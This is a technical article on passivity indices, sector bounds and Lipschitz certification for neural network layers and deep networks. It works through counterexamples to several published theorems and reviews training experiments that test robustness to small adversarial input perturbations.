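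| Sum of two norms | −1.518 | [−0.90, 2.21] |
| Matrix inequality (Λ = I) | −0.855 | [−0.59, 1.90] |

Only the matrix inequality recovers the layer's true gain of 1.9, but it isn't needed for the gain alone because the spectral norm of W is already 1.9. The matrix inequality also gives the lower slope, which limits how far the response can go against the perturbation to 0.59 times the perturbation's size, where a gain bound would allow 1.9. This tighter limit can help only when layers are combined.

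Restricting the inputs can improve the indices further. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) begin by bounding every pre-activation over a region of inputs. A ReLU unit that stays active over the whole region gets the slope range [1, 1], and one that stays inactive gets [0, 0]. In the 2 × 2 example, if each input entry stays within 0.1 of its clean value, no pre-activation can move by more than 0.19. If both pre-activations are above 0.19 at the clean input, the layer is linear on the region and its sector is [0.1, 1.9], with δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.095. So a ReLU layer can have a positive ν locally, though not over all inputs.

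Solving a matrix inequality at every training step is slow, and Aquino and colleagues therefore derive a cap on the spectral norm that implies theirs. For ReLU it reduces to

‖W‖ ≤ (2|ν| − 1)/(δ + |ν|), with ν below −½.

At δ = 0.4 and ν = −2, the indices the paper chooses for whole networks, this condition allows a norm of 1.25. That is close to 1.31, the best possible bound from the norm alone. The paper's proof uses |αβ| where it should use αβ, which makes no difference for ReLU or leaky ReLU but breaks the result for activations that decrease somewhere. For GELU at the same indices, the condition admits W = −1.49I. Where GELU is steepest, that layer has Δu·Δy ≈ −1.68|Δu|², but the inequality requires at least −0.87|Δu|². The paper also gives the sector for δ = 0.4 and ν = −2 as roughly (−0.215, 0.465). The correct slopes are −1.31 and 3.81, and the printed ones belong to δ = 4 and ν =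 −0.4.

### A published condition that fails

The *Robust Design* paper, which Rahnama and colleagues published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, has a far more generous cap. Its Theorem 3 says that a layer with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations has the indices (δ, ν), for δ > 0 and δν ≤ 1/4, whenever

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ.

In a worked example, Rahnama and colleagues give the first layer of a digit classifier the indices δ = 0.92 and ν = 0.27, which cap the spectral norm of its weight matrix at 1.768. The matrix W = −I satisfies this cap, with a spectral norm of 1. Where all units are active, this layer has Δu·Δy = −|Δu|², but the index inequality requires at least (0.92 + 0.27)|Δu|² = 1.19|Δu|². The theorem is therefore false. Reversing the sign of ν leaves the cap unchanged, and W = −I still violates the inequality, which then requires at least 0.65|Δu|². With ν = −0.27, the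 valid cap from the norm alone is 0.224, about an eighth of the published one.

Hardly any layer could have the indices in the example, because they describe the sector [0.5, 0.587], which requires every response to be between 0.5 and 0.587 times the size of the perturbation. No square weight matrix W meets this requirement with leaky ReLU of slope 0.1 for negative inputs, the version Aquino and colleagues use. If W is invertible, some inputs make every unit active and others make every unit inactive, and the responses to the same small Δu in these two cases differ by a factor of ten, while the sector allows a factor of at most 1.17. If W is not invertible, some nonzero perturbation produces no response, which violates the lower bound of 0.5.

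The error comes from the direction of the proof. It starts from the index inequality and applies the bound

Δu·Δy ≤ |Δu|²/(2δ) + (δ/2)|Δy|²,

which follows from expanding |Δu − δΔy|² ≥ 0. Substituting it, and replacing −ν by |ν|, gives

|Δy|² ≤ (1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ)|Δu|².

So every layer with these indices obeys this gain bound. The proof then makes W small enough for the gain bound to hold and concludes that the layer has the indices. This does not follow, because many maps, including W = −I, satisfy the gain bound without satisfying the inequality it was derived from.

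The proof also mishandles a square. The gain bound limits |Δy|², so the matching condition would cap ‖W‖², not ‖W‖. To get from ‖W‖² to ‖W‖, the paper asserts that ‖W‖² lies between the spectral radius of W (the size of its largest eigenvalue) and that radius plus a small positive number. This is false for a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is 100, in the top right corner, which has a spectral radius of 0 and a squared norm of 10,000. The theorem then uses the symbol for the spectral radius to mean the spectral norm. As a result, the published cap does not guarantee even the gain bound that the proof was meant to establish, √1.768 (about 1.33), because a layer at the cap can have a gain of 1.768.

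Holding the spectral norm below 1.768 still keeps the layer's gain below 1.768, but this bound does not depend on passivity. The constraint does not give the layer the indices that the paper's theorem about whole networks assumes.

When ν is positive and δ is fixed, a larger ν lowers the largest permitted norm, because the upper slope b falls as ν rises. Rahnama and colleagues also remark the opposite, that a larger ν permits a larger norm. A layer that really had δ = 0.92 and ν = 0.27 would need a norm of at most 0.587 wherever all its units were active.

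### Layers that reduce dimension

The digit classifier in these experiments takes 784 pixels and has layers of 50, 20 and 10 units. Rahnama and colleagues assign all three layers a positive ν, which is impossible. The first weight matrix has 50 rows and 784 columns, so at least 734 independent directions of input change satisfy WΔu = 0. Along any of them Δy is zero, with or without padding, and the index inequality becomes 0 ≥ ν|Δu|², so ν cannot be positive. The same argument applies to the second layer, which has at least 30 such directions, and the third, which has at least 10.

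The whole classifier has the same limit, since later layers cannot recover a perturbation that the first layer removes. The limit also applies when the first layer is wider than the input, if the network outputs fewer scores than it has inputs. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from a sphere around an image into a space with fewer dimensions than the image gives the same output at two opposite points of the sphere. This is true of every sphere, however small, so ν cannot be positive even in the neighbourhood of a single image.

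A padded layer with δ ≥ 0 can almost never achieve even ν = 0. Suppose Wk = 0 for some direction k, and perturb the input by k plus a small multiple t of another vector w. Where all units are active, the response is t times the padded vector Ww. Its dot product with the perturbation contains the term t(k·Ww), which, if nonzero, dominates for small t and changes sign with t. The dot product can therefore stay nonnegative only if every response is perpendicular to every such k. If the 50 rows of W are independent, the responses fill all 50 output coordinates, so this condition holds only if the layer puts no weight on any pixel except the 50 that the padding pairs with its outputs. No useful first layer has this structure, so ν is normally negative, as much because of the layer's shape as because of its weights.

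Convolutional layers follow the same rules because a convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, usually a large, repetitive one. Pooling, which many convolutional networks use to shrink an image between layers, also reduces dimension. Rahnama and colleagues argue that pooling leaves their conditions intact because it can only shrink changes. That argument supports a bound on gain, but a positive ν sets a minimum for the response. Average pooling violates any such minimum because raising one pixel in a pooled group and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

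Padding is also avoidable, because every ReLU layer, whatever its widths, satisfies the general quadratic supply rate with Q = −I, S = ½W and R = 0. This is the activation's inequality, Δy·(WΔu − Δy) ≥ 0. Pauli and colleagues allow rectangular S partly for this reason. Aquino and colleagues, who include Rahnama, accept negative ν and describe a positive one as possibly too conservative, but a layer that reduces dimension cannot have a positive ν.

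### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch F, so that y = u + F(u). The direct path is the skip connection. Its effect on a sector is easy to state: if the branch lies in [a, b], the block lies in [a + 1, b + 1]. In terms of indices, a branch with (δ, ν) gives a block with

δ/(1 + 2δ) and (1 + δ + ν)/(1 + 2δ).

The skip connection can lower or raise the gain bound, depending on the branch's sector. A branch in [0, 1] gives a block in [1, 2], which doubles the bound, while a branch in [−2, 0] gives a block in [−1, 1], which halves it.

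Rahnama and colleagues argue that skip connections weaken robustness. They substitute y = u + F(u) into the index inequality and correctly find that, for δ < ½, the block has indices (δ, ν) exactly when the branch has δ/(1 − 2δ) and (ν + δ − 1)/(1 − 2δ). To make both branch indices positive, they need δ < ½ and ν + δ > 1, which they read as stricter requirements caused by the skip connection. But in their experiments on photographs of house numbers, they swap the pairs, reporting (0.351, 0.711) for some layers inside a block and (1.16, 0.20) for the whole block. The first pair corresponds to a sector of about [1.37, 1.48] and the second to about [0.32, 0.55]. A skip connection should raise both slopes by 1, but here both fall by about 1.

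Their informal point is sounder. The direct path passes a perturbation on unchanged, and the branch adds to it when its response points in the same direction, so the gain can reach 1 plus the branch's gain. This is a reason to control the branch, but it doesn't settle whether residual networks are less robust than others.

Some residual layers have a gain of exactly 1 by construction. Their designers follow the activation with the transposed weights. The map Wᵀφ(Wu + b) has differences WᵀDWΔu, and for ReLU the matrix WᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². This map therefore lies in the sector [0, ‖W‖²] no matter how W rotates or mixes its inputs, which the layer φ(Wu + b) alone does not achieve. One such design, known as CPL, which Brau and colleagues describe in their tutorial, is

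y = u − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀφ(Wu + b).

The subtracted branch lies in [−2, 0] and the block lies in [−1, 1]. Brau and colleagues report that such residual terms improved performance in an empirical comparison by Prach and colleagues. This is direct evidence that a skip connection does not make a robustness guarantee harder to obtain.

Skip connections can also guarantee a minimum response. If the direct path is μu and the branch has gain c < μ, the branch can never cancel the direct path, and the block lies in the sector [μ − c, μ + c]. In particular, Δu·Δy ≥ (μ − c)|Δu|². This property, called strong monotonicity, is the index inequality with δ = 0 and ν = μ − c > 0. With μ = 1 and c = 0.5, the joint indices are δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.375. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recommends this construction for networks that must be incrementally passive. It does not conflict with the dimension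 argument, because its input and output must have the same dimension.

The sector around μ is symmetric and wastes half its width if the branch never pushes backwards. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build a deep branch with that property. Every hidden layer of the branch receives the original input through weights U as well as the previous layer's output, and every hidden layer contributes to the block's output through weights Y. Let the matrix V hold the weights between hidden layers, and let κ be the width of the desired sector. Their conditions, for activations with slopes between 0 and 1, are

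Y = UᵀΛ, and 2Λ − ΛV − VᵀΛ − (2/κ)YᵀY has no negative eigenvalue,

for some diagonal Λ with positive entries. The first condition is the transposed-weights idea again. To see why the conditions suffice, write Δz for the change in all hidden units together. The activation inequality gives

ΔzᵀΛ(VΔz + UΔu − Δz) ≥ 0.

The branch's output changes by ΔF = YΔz, so the first condition gives ΔzᵀΛUΔu = ΔF·Δu. The second condition then gives ΔF·Δu ≥ |ΔF|²/κ. The branch therefore has δ = 1/κ and ν = 0, so it lies in the sector [0, κ], and the block lies in [μ, μ + κ].

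Wang and colleagues put orthogonal layers, which preserve length, between blocks of this kind and call the result a BiLipNet. The network is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the size of the response stays between two fixed multiples of the size of the perturbation. They tested it by fitting a step function with a certified minimum of 0.1 and a certified gain of 10. It achieved much tighter bounds than networks that control each branch by its spectral norm, but used about one and a half times as many parameters.

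The lower bound makes the network invertible, which matters for generative models and for learned loss functions that need a single minimum. Wang and colleagues point out that the two bounds also behave better than monotonicity when blocks are chained. The lower bounds of the blocks multiply together, as do the upper bounds. Monotonicity can disappear after two steps. For example, a rotation by 60 degrees is strongly monotone, but two of them rotate by 120 degrees, which leaves every perturbation pointing partly opposite to its original direction.

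## From layers to the whole network

A chain of passive layers is not always passive, because the angles between perturbation and response can add up along the chain, as when two 60° rotations combine into a 120° rotation. The same can happen in systems with memory. In *Series Interconnection of Passive Systems*, a worked example from MathWorks' control software, the series combination of two passive linear systems has an input index of about −1.29, so it is not passive.

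Certifying a network from its layers requires knowing how much passivity the chain of layers loses and whether the remaining passivity still limits the network's gain.

### The secant criterion

The first answer came from studying biochemical feedback loops, such as a chain of reactions whose end product slows the first reaction. The small-gain theorem guarantees that a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. For a loop of n simple linear stages with negative feedback, the secant criterion allows a product of up to (sec(π/n))ⁿ, where the secant is one divided by the cosine. The limit is 8 for three stages, 4 for four and about 2.9 for five, and it falls towards 1 as the loop gets longer.

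Sontag (2005), in *A notion of passivity gain and a generalization of the "secant condition"*, extended the criterion to nonlinear systems with a positive output index. Sontag's "secant gain" is the smallest γ for which |y|² ≤ γu·y, so it equals 1/δ when ν = 0. If θ is the angle between input and output, the same condition reads

|y| ≤ γ|u|cos θ.

A response can therefore be large only if it points nearly the same way as the input. *The Singular Angle of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) extends this idea with a stability condition for loops that depends only on angles.

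Arcak (2005), in *Diagonal Stability for a Class of Interconnected Passive Systems*, proved the criterion by a different route and used it to measure the loss of passivity in an open chain. Arcak and Sontag published a joint version in 2006, and Yu and Antsaklis restated the result in terms of passivity indices. Suppose n systems in series have positive output indices δ₁, …, δₙ, each holding with an input index of zero. Then the chain satisfies Δu·Δy ≥ −s|Δu|² for every s greater than

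cos(π/(n+1))ⁿ⁺¹ / (δ₁δ₂⋯δₙ).

In other words, the chain has an input shortage just above this value. For layers without memory, the value itself also works.

Sontag's argument about loops gives a short proof. Let θₗ be the angle by which layer l turns its perturbation. Multiplying the layers' inequalities bounds |Δy| by |Δu| times the product of the cosines of these angles, divided by the product of the output indices. If Δy has a component opposite to Δu, let θₙ₊₁ be the angle between Δy and −Δu. The n + 1 angles lead from Δu to −Δu, so they add up to at least π. The product of their cosines is largest when every angle equals π/(n+1), which gives the formula.

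The case n = 2 can be worked out by hand. Let each layer rotate the plane by θ and multiply lengths by cos θ. Then Δu·Δy and |Δy|² both equal cos²θ|Δu|², so each layer has an output index of exactly 1. Two of them in series give

Δu·Δy = cos²θ cos 2θ |Δu|².

The factor is lowest at θ = 60°, where it is ¼ × (−½) = −1/8. This shortage of 1/8 matches the formula, which gives cos(60°)³ = 1/8. For any depth n, layers with θ = π/(n+1) attain the formula's bound, so no better general constant exists. MathWorks checks the formula on its own example, where it gives a lower bound of −2.42 on the input index. The actual index is −1.29.

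The constant is 0.125 for two layers, 0.25 for three, 0.35 for four, 0.63 for ten and 0.95 for a hundred, so the bound loses information about direction quickly as depth increases. A gain bound of 1/(δ₁⋯δₙ) already implies a shortage of at most 1/(δ₁⋯δₙ), because the dot product cannot fall below −|Δu||Δy|. Passivity reduces that figure eightfold for two layers but by only 5 percent for a hundred.

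Yu and Antsaklis prove a second result of the same form for systems with positive input indices. A chain of these systems has an output shortage just above cos(π/(n+1))ⁿ⁺¹ divided by the product of the input indices. Only the first result's assumptions bound the gain. They give each layer a positive output index δₗ, which limits its gain to 1/δₗ, so the gain of the chain is at most the product of these limits, even if the chain is no longer passive. The shortage formula does not provide this bound, because it leaves the chain's output index at zero. The second result assumes a positive input index and concludes a negative output index, and neither limits the size of a response.

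In *A Generalisation of the Secant Criterion*, Pates (2023) derives four criteria for loops from one theorem, and they show the same contrast. The small-gain and secant criteria require the geometric mean of the systems' indices to be small. The criterion based on input indices requires the geometric mean to exceed cos(π/n), and the "large gain theorem" requires it to exceed 1.

### Adding the layers' inequalities

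The first result needs every layer to have a positive output index together with an input index of zero, which layers that mix their inputs rarely have. Yu and Antsaklis also give a test for arbitrary indices. Write Δy₀ for Δu and Δyₗ for the change in the output of layer l, so that Δyₙ is Δy. Adding the inequalities of all the layers gives

Σ (Δyₗ₋₁·Δyₗ − δₗ|Δyₗ|² − νₗ|Δyₗ₋₁|²) ≥ 0.

The network has the indices (δ, ν) if Δu·Δy − δ|Δy|² − ν|Δu|² is at least as large as this sum for all vectors Δy₀, …, Δyₙ, including combinations that no network produces. The difference between the two sides is a quadratic expression, whose matrix Yu and Antsaklis call −A. For three layers, with semicolons between the rows, it is

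[ ν₁ − ν, −½, 0, ½ ; −½, δ₁ + ν₂, −½, 0 ; 0, −½, δ₂ + ν₃, −½ ; ½, 0, −½, δ₃ − δ ].

The test succeeds if −A has no negative eigenvalue. The middle entries on the diagonal are sums because each hidden signal is the output of one layer and the input of the next. An excess at one layer's output can therefore make up for a shortage at the next layer's input.

Yu and Antsaklis check the eigenvalues indirectly, by requiring −A to be quasi-dominant. A matrix is quasi-dominant if multiplying each column by its own positive number p₀, …, pₙ can make the diagonal entry in every row at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. In the simplest version, every p is 1. Each row has two other entries of size ½, so every diagonal entry must be at least 1. If each middle sum δₗ + νₗ₊₁ meets that requirement, the network has the indices δ = δₙ − 1 and ν = ν₁ − 1.

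Quasi-dominance is stricter than necessary because it ignores signs. When all the diagonal entries are equal, −A has no negative eigenvalue as long as those entries are at least cos(π/(n+1)), which is about 0.71 for three layers. Quasi-dominance requires 1.

Ignoring signs has another consequence. If −A is quasi-dominant, it remains so when the two corner entries change from ½ to −½. The changed matrix is the test for the same network with the sign of its output reversed. So quasi-dominance proves two inequalities at once:

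Δu·Δy ≥ δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² and −Δu·Δy ≥ δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|².

Adding them gives δ|Δy|² + ν|Δu|² ≤ 0, which is impossible for a nonzero perturbation if δ and ν are both positive. The quasi-dominance test can therefore never certify a network with two positive indices, whatever its layers.

### Theorem 4 and its worked example

Rahnama and colleagues apply this test to neural networks in Theorem 4 of *Robust Design*. The theorem is correct as stated, provided the layers have their assumed indices and −A is quasi-dominant. However, to obtain two positive indices for the network, they recommend choosing ν between 0 and ν₁, choosing δ between 0 and δₙ, and making every middle sum greater than 1. Those conditions cover the middle rows of −A but not the first or last, and by the argument above, no choice of layer indices could satisfy all the rows.

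Their worked example is a three-layer network whose layers have the indices (0.92, 0.27), (0.78, 0.32) and (1.08, 0.23), written as (δ, ν). The overall indices are supposed to be (1.0, 0.24). The paper gives −A the diagonal entries 0.03, 1.24, 1.11 and 0.08, although the third should be 0.78 + 0.23 = 1.01. It calls the matrix quasi-dominant and positive definite, and reports two matrix norms, neither of which has any bearing on the matter. In a positive definite matrix, the determinant formed from the first two rows and columns must be positive. Here it is

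0.03 × 1.24 − 0.5² = −0.21.

The smallest eigenvalue of −A is about −0.56, with or without the correction.

The overall indices are false as well as unproved. The layers' own indices place them in the sectors [0.50, 0.59], [0.62, 0.67] and [0.43, 0.50]. The lower slopes are all positive, so the lower and upper slopes each multiply along the chain, and the network's response must be between 0.13 and 0.20 times the size of the perturbation. The overall indices (1.0, 0.24) describe the sector [0.4, 0.6], which requires a response of at least 0.4 times the perturbation, more than any chain of layers with the listed indices can produce. The other designs in the paper's appendix, for networks of up to 50 layers, also have two positive overall indices, so none of them can pass the test.

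The test does certify something for these three layers. Choosing δ = 0.08 and ν = −0.73 makes the diagonal entries 1, 1.24, 1.01 and 1, so every row passes. The upper slope for that pair is

b = (1 + √(1 + 4 × 0.08 × 0.73)) / (2 × 0.08) ≈ 13.2.

The test guarantees a gain of at most about 13.2, while multiplying the layers' own gains gives a bound of 0.587 × 0.667 × 0.5 ≈ 0.196. The test therefore does not rule out a thirteenfold magnification, even though each of the three layers shrinks every perturbation.

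Part of this loss comes from setting every p to 1. The table shows the results of better versions of the calculation for the same layer indices.

| Calculation | Network indices (δ, ν) | Gain bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-dominance, every p equal to 1 | (0.08, −0.73) | 13.2 |
| Quasi-dominance, best choice of p | (0.55, −1.76) | 2.9 |
| −A has no negative eigenvalue | (0.60, −0.81) | 2.3 |
| Product of the layers' gains | not needed | 0.196 |

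Adding the two inequalities that quasi-dominance proves directly gives a gain bound of √(|ν|/δ) when δ is positive and ν is negative. This bound is 3.0 for the first pair, down from 13.2, and 1.6 at best, which is still eight times the product.

Aquino and colleagues use the same test but state it as an eigenvalue condition on A, which avoids the losses from quasi-dominance. They print the layers' output indices with the wrong sign in the middle entries, so anyone applying the theorem should use the matrix from Yu and Antsaklis.

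### Weighted sums and the product of gains

The remaining loss comes from adding the inequalities as they stand. Two layers with gains b₁ and b₂ show what is missing. Their gain bounds are

b₁²|Δu|² − |Δy₁|² ≥ 0 and b₂²|Δy₁|² − |Δy₂|² ≥ 0.

A plain sum leaves the term (b₂² − 1)|Δy₁|², which is a problem whenever b₂ is greater than 1. If the first inequality is multiplied by b₂² before adding, the terms in Δy₁ cancel and the sum is

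b₁²b₂²|Δu|² − |Δy₂|² ≥ 0,

which says that the gain is at most b₁b₂.

The same method works directly on the passivity inequalities. If every layer has a positive δₗ and a nonzero sector width, there are positive multipliers for which the weighted sum proves a gain of exactly b₁b₂⋯bₙ, where bₗ is the layer's upper slope. In the three-layer example, multipliers of 1.63, 8.33 and 12.5 give a gain of 0.196. Most of the improvement there comes from giving the layers' inequalities more weight than the one to be proved. A single multiplier of 5.6 for all three layers, with a pure gain bound as the target, already gives 0.21.

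In other networks, the multipliers must differ between layers. One example is a network made of two copies of the 2 × 2 ReLU layer with 1 on the diagonal of its weight matrix and 0.9 elsewhere. With the indices found for this layer earlier, δ = 0.763 and ν = −0.855, the middle entry of −A is 0.763 − 0.855 = −0.092. A matrix with a negative diagonal entry always has a negative eigenvalue, so the plain test cannot certify any δ and ν for the network from these indices. Giving the first layer's inequality 3.61 times the weight of the second's proves a gain of 1.9² = 3.61, the same as the product of the two layers' gains.

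A ReLU network also shows why a plain sum cannot be right in general. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weight matrix by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the rescaling changes the layers' indices and the result of the plain test. Suitable multipliers cancel this effect.

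Control theorists have long used such multipliers. Arcak's proof shows that, for a loop of this type, the secant criterion holds exactly when suitable multipliers exist. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) describes the calculation as checking whether the excess of passivity in each subsystem outweighs the loss from connecting them. Yu and Antsaklis use multipliers in both of their secant results, but not in the general test.

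The earlier paper *Passivity of Cascaded Systems Based on The Analysis of Passivity Indices* (Yu and Antsaklis, 2009) gives a weighted version for arbitrary indices, but its proof relies on a matrix identity that holds only when all the multipliers are equal. The result itself is also false. As a counterexample, let the first layer be y = u/2, with indices (2, 0), and the second y = −u, with indices (0, −1). The formula gives the chain two indices just below −1/8, which would make Δu·Δy at least about −0.16|Δu|². But the chain is y = −u/2, so Δu·Δy is −0.5|Δu|².

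With correct multipliers, the weighted sum bounds the network's gain by the product of the layers' gains. No method that uses only the layers' indices can prove a smaller bound, because the layers y = bₗu satisfy all the index inequalities and a chain of them has a gain of exactly b₁b₂⋯bₙ. A pair of indices therefore gives no better gain bound than b alone. Passivity can still give information about the direction of the network's response, but this information weakens with depth, as the secant constants show.

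*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the product bound arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because a standard iterative method computes spectral norms efficiently, but notes that it can be far too pessimistic. The bound holds for every activation with a gain of at most 1, so it does not use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are never negative. Improving on it requires an inequality that contains the weight matrices of several layers at once, and indices computed separately for each layer do not retain that information.

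### Depth and the first and last layers

Rahnama and colleagues conclude from Theorem 4 that, in networks without skip connections, the success of an attack does not depend on the network's depth, and that the spectral norms of the first and last layers have the largest effect on robustness. Both conclusions seem to come from the layout of the matrix. The overall indices appear only in its corners, next to ν₁ and δₙ, and adding layers only adds rows in the middle.

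The simplest version of the test does give a result that is independent of depth, since the indices δₙ − 1 and ν₁ − 1 stay the same however many middle layers there are. But every middle sum must be at least 1. If the layers all have the same slopes a and b, with a + b positive, then

δ + ν = (1 + ab)/(a + b),

and this is at least 1 exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0. So either b is at most 1, or a is at least 1. In the second case δ is at most ½, which makes the certified output index negative and leaves the gain unlimited. The only case with a useful result is the one in which every layer has a gain of at most 1.

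For such layers, the conclusion follows without passivity, because the product of their gains is at most 1 at any depth. If each layer instead has a gain of up to 1.1, the product bound is 2.6 after 10 layers and 117 after 50. Ten layers with an upper slope of 0.587, like the first layer in the worked example, would shrink every difference between inputs to less than half a percent of its size. That would suppress an attacker's perturbation, but also the differences the classifier needs to tell images apart.

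The limits that Rahnama and colleagues place on the weights during training show the same dependence. In the three-layer design above, the spectral norms are capped at 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01, and the product of these caps guarantees a gain of at most 4.4. Their whole-network formula gives 1.2 for the indices (1.0, 0.24). One of their five-layer designs, for the AlexNet image classifier, has four caps of 2.52 and one of 2.02. The product of these caps is 81, but the formula gives 1.4. The true gains of the trained networks may be well below these products, but the caps alone do not prove it.

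Every layer, including the first and last, counts equally in the product of gains, so halving any one gain halves the bound. But the size of one layer's norm, taken alone, does not indicate how robust the network is. In a ReLU network, moving a factor of 10 from the first weight matrix to the second changes both spectral norms but leaves the network's outputs the same.

Even the requirement that δ be smaller than δₙ comes from using the plain sum. For example, two layers that each halve their input each have an output index δ of 1 and an input index ν of ¼. Together they divide the input by 4, and with ν = 0 the pair has an output index of 4, four times that of the last layer.

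## Training networks with passivity-based penalties: the 2019 and 2020 experiments

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff trained networks with passivity-based penalties in two studies, a 2019 workshop paper and the 2020 *Robust Design* paper. Their theorems contain errors, but these do not affect the experimental results. Many of the networks held up better under attack than ordinary ones, though the measurements suggest a simpler explanation than passivity.

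### One constant added to every input

The attacker in the 2019 study can only add the same number c to every entry of the input. Rahnama and colleagues chose this weak attacker to show how control theory could apply, and they acknowledge that it has little practical importance. The restriction simplifies the algebra. When every entry of Δu is c, Δu·WΔu equals c² times the sum of all the weights in W, and |Δu|² equals nc², where n is the number of inputs. A linear layer therefore satisfies Δu·Δy ≥ ν|Δu|² against this attacker whenever its weights add up to at least nν. Because the networks use leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs, Rahnama and colleagues raise the threshold to nν/a. During training, each layer's penalty is the amount by which its summed weights fall short of the threshold, or zero if they reach it.

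The threshold does not guarantee the inequality, even for this attacker. In a layer with two inputs, a = 0.5, ν = 1 and a diagonal W with entries 5.1 and −1, the weights add up to 4.1, just above the threshold of 4. If the first unit has a negative pre-activation and the second a positive one, a small shift (c, c) produces the response (2.55c, −c). Δu·Δy is then 1.55c², but the inequality requires at least 2c². The two entries of the response also differ, so the next layer receives a kind of perturbation that its threshold does not cover.

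Rahnama and colleagues tested the penalty on six regression tasks from five public datasets. The targets were house prices in Boston, murders in American communities, the position of a CT slice along the body, a risk score for malware, and the wear of a compressor and of a turbine in a simulated ship's engine. They reduced every input to ten numbers and scaled every target to lie between 0 and 1. They then trained networks with 2, 6 or 12 hidden layers of ten units each, using a = 0.5 and a target of ν = 1 in every layer. To attack a network, they used hill climbing to find the worst shift with a norm of at most 0.5, which is an easy search because the attacker chooses only one number.

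The squared ratio |Δy|²/|Δu|² did not exceed the study's theoretical bound at any test point. On many of the tasks the bound was far above the worst observed ratio, although the two were nearly equal for the turbine network with six hidden layers. Rahnama and colleagues attribute the wide gaps to the fact that the bound is meant to cover all possible inputs, not just those that occur in the data.

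Most of the trained layers ended up with ν at or slightly above 1. Rahnama and colleagues regard a larger ν as a sign of resilience, but a positive ν sets only a minimum for the response. With ten inputs, the threshold is 20, so the sums of a hidden layer's ten rows of weights must average 2. If none of the row sums is negative, a shift of c in every input raises the layer's outputs by at least c on average. The penalty therefore pushes each hidden layer to pass on the attacker's shift at full strength or more.

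### A bound with a free constant

To get from these minimum responses to an upper bound, the 2019 proof needs an additional term. Let Δyₗ be the change in the output of layer l, for N layers in total. The proof claims that

Δu·Δy_N + s|Δy_N|² ≥ η(|Δy₁|² + … + |Δy_N|²)

for some positive η, where s is any number above cos(π/(N+1))ᴺ⁺¹ divided by the product of the layers' input indices. This s is the output shortage from the secant criterion. (The study writes η as ε, the letter it also uses for the size of the attack.) For any positive β, Δu·Δy_N is at most β|Δu|²/2 + |Δy_N|²/(2β). Substituting this and dropping the hidden layers' terms gives the published bound,

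|Δy_N|² ≤ β|Δu|² / [2(η − s − 1/(2β))].

The best choice of β is 1/(η − s), which reduces the bound to |Δu|²/(η − s)².

β can take almost any value that keeps the denominator positive, as Rahnama and colleagues state, because it enters through an inequality that always holds. They say the same of η, but the layers themselves determine which values of η satisfy the claim. In a network of three layers that each double their input, for example, each layer has an input index of 2, so s can be as low as about 1/32. Setting η = 1 would then give an upper bound on the squared ratio of 1/(1 − 1/32)², or about 1.07, but the network's true gain is 8, so the true squared ratio is 64. Setting η = 100 would lower the bound to about 0.0001, and raising η further would bring it arbitrarily close to zero for any network.

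For a perturbation of size 1, the responses of this chain's three layers have sizes 2, 4 and 8. The left-hand side of the claim is then 8 + 64/32 = 10 and the right-hand side is 84η, so the claim holds for η up to about 0.119. The largest such η gives a bound of about 130 on the squared ratio, roughly twice the true value.

Finding a useful η requires knowing the layers' gains, which the input indices do not limit. Rahnama and colleagues calculated the bounds in their plots from the input indices of the trained layers, but they give no values for η and β. The absence of violations therefore shows only that the constants they used made the bounds loose enough to hold for these networks.

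### The 2020 study and its training procedure

The *Robust Design* paper no longer limits the attacker to constant shifts and allows any perturbation with a Euclidean norm of at most ε. It also replaces the minimum on summed weights with a maximum on each layer's spectral norm. Rahnama and colleagues choose a pair (δ, ν) for each layer, with δν ≤ 1/4, and use it to set the cap at 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ. During training, they estimate the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. They then use regularization to keep the norm below the cap. For a convolutional layer, they apply the same limit to the matrix that represents the convolution.

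These caps do not ensure that the layers have their intended indices (the matrix −I is a counterexample), so in practice the method is spectral-norm regularization with a separate limit for each layer. Earlier spectral-norm methods applied one limit to all layers. Rahnama and colleagues argue that separate limits leave the middle layers more freedom to learn. They also adjusted the caps by cross-validation. In one network, the last layer's indices would allow a norm of 1.28, but its cap was set to 1.01.

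They trained a three-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits), AlexNet on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), a residual network on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ResNet50, a deeper residual network, on ImageNet. Training lasted 200 epochs, and pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The comparison networks had either no regularization, weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) or the same spectral-norm cap in every layer.

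Most of the tests use two attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes a single step of length ε in the direction that increases the network's loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and any step that lands outside the ball of radius ε around the original input is moved back into it. Rahnama and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps of length 0.02ε. Their largest ε was 0.4, which is small for a colour photograph. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than two levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

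### Accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10, the most accurate of the three main AlexNet designs correctly classified 51.0% of test images under PGD at ε = 0.4, compared with 36.7% for the network without regularization. At ε = 0.1, their accuracies were 72.0% and 73.0%, so the caps helped only against the larger perturbations.

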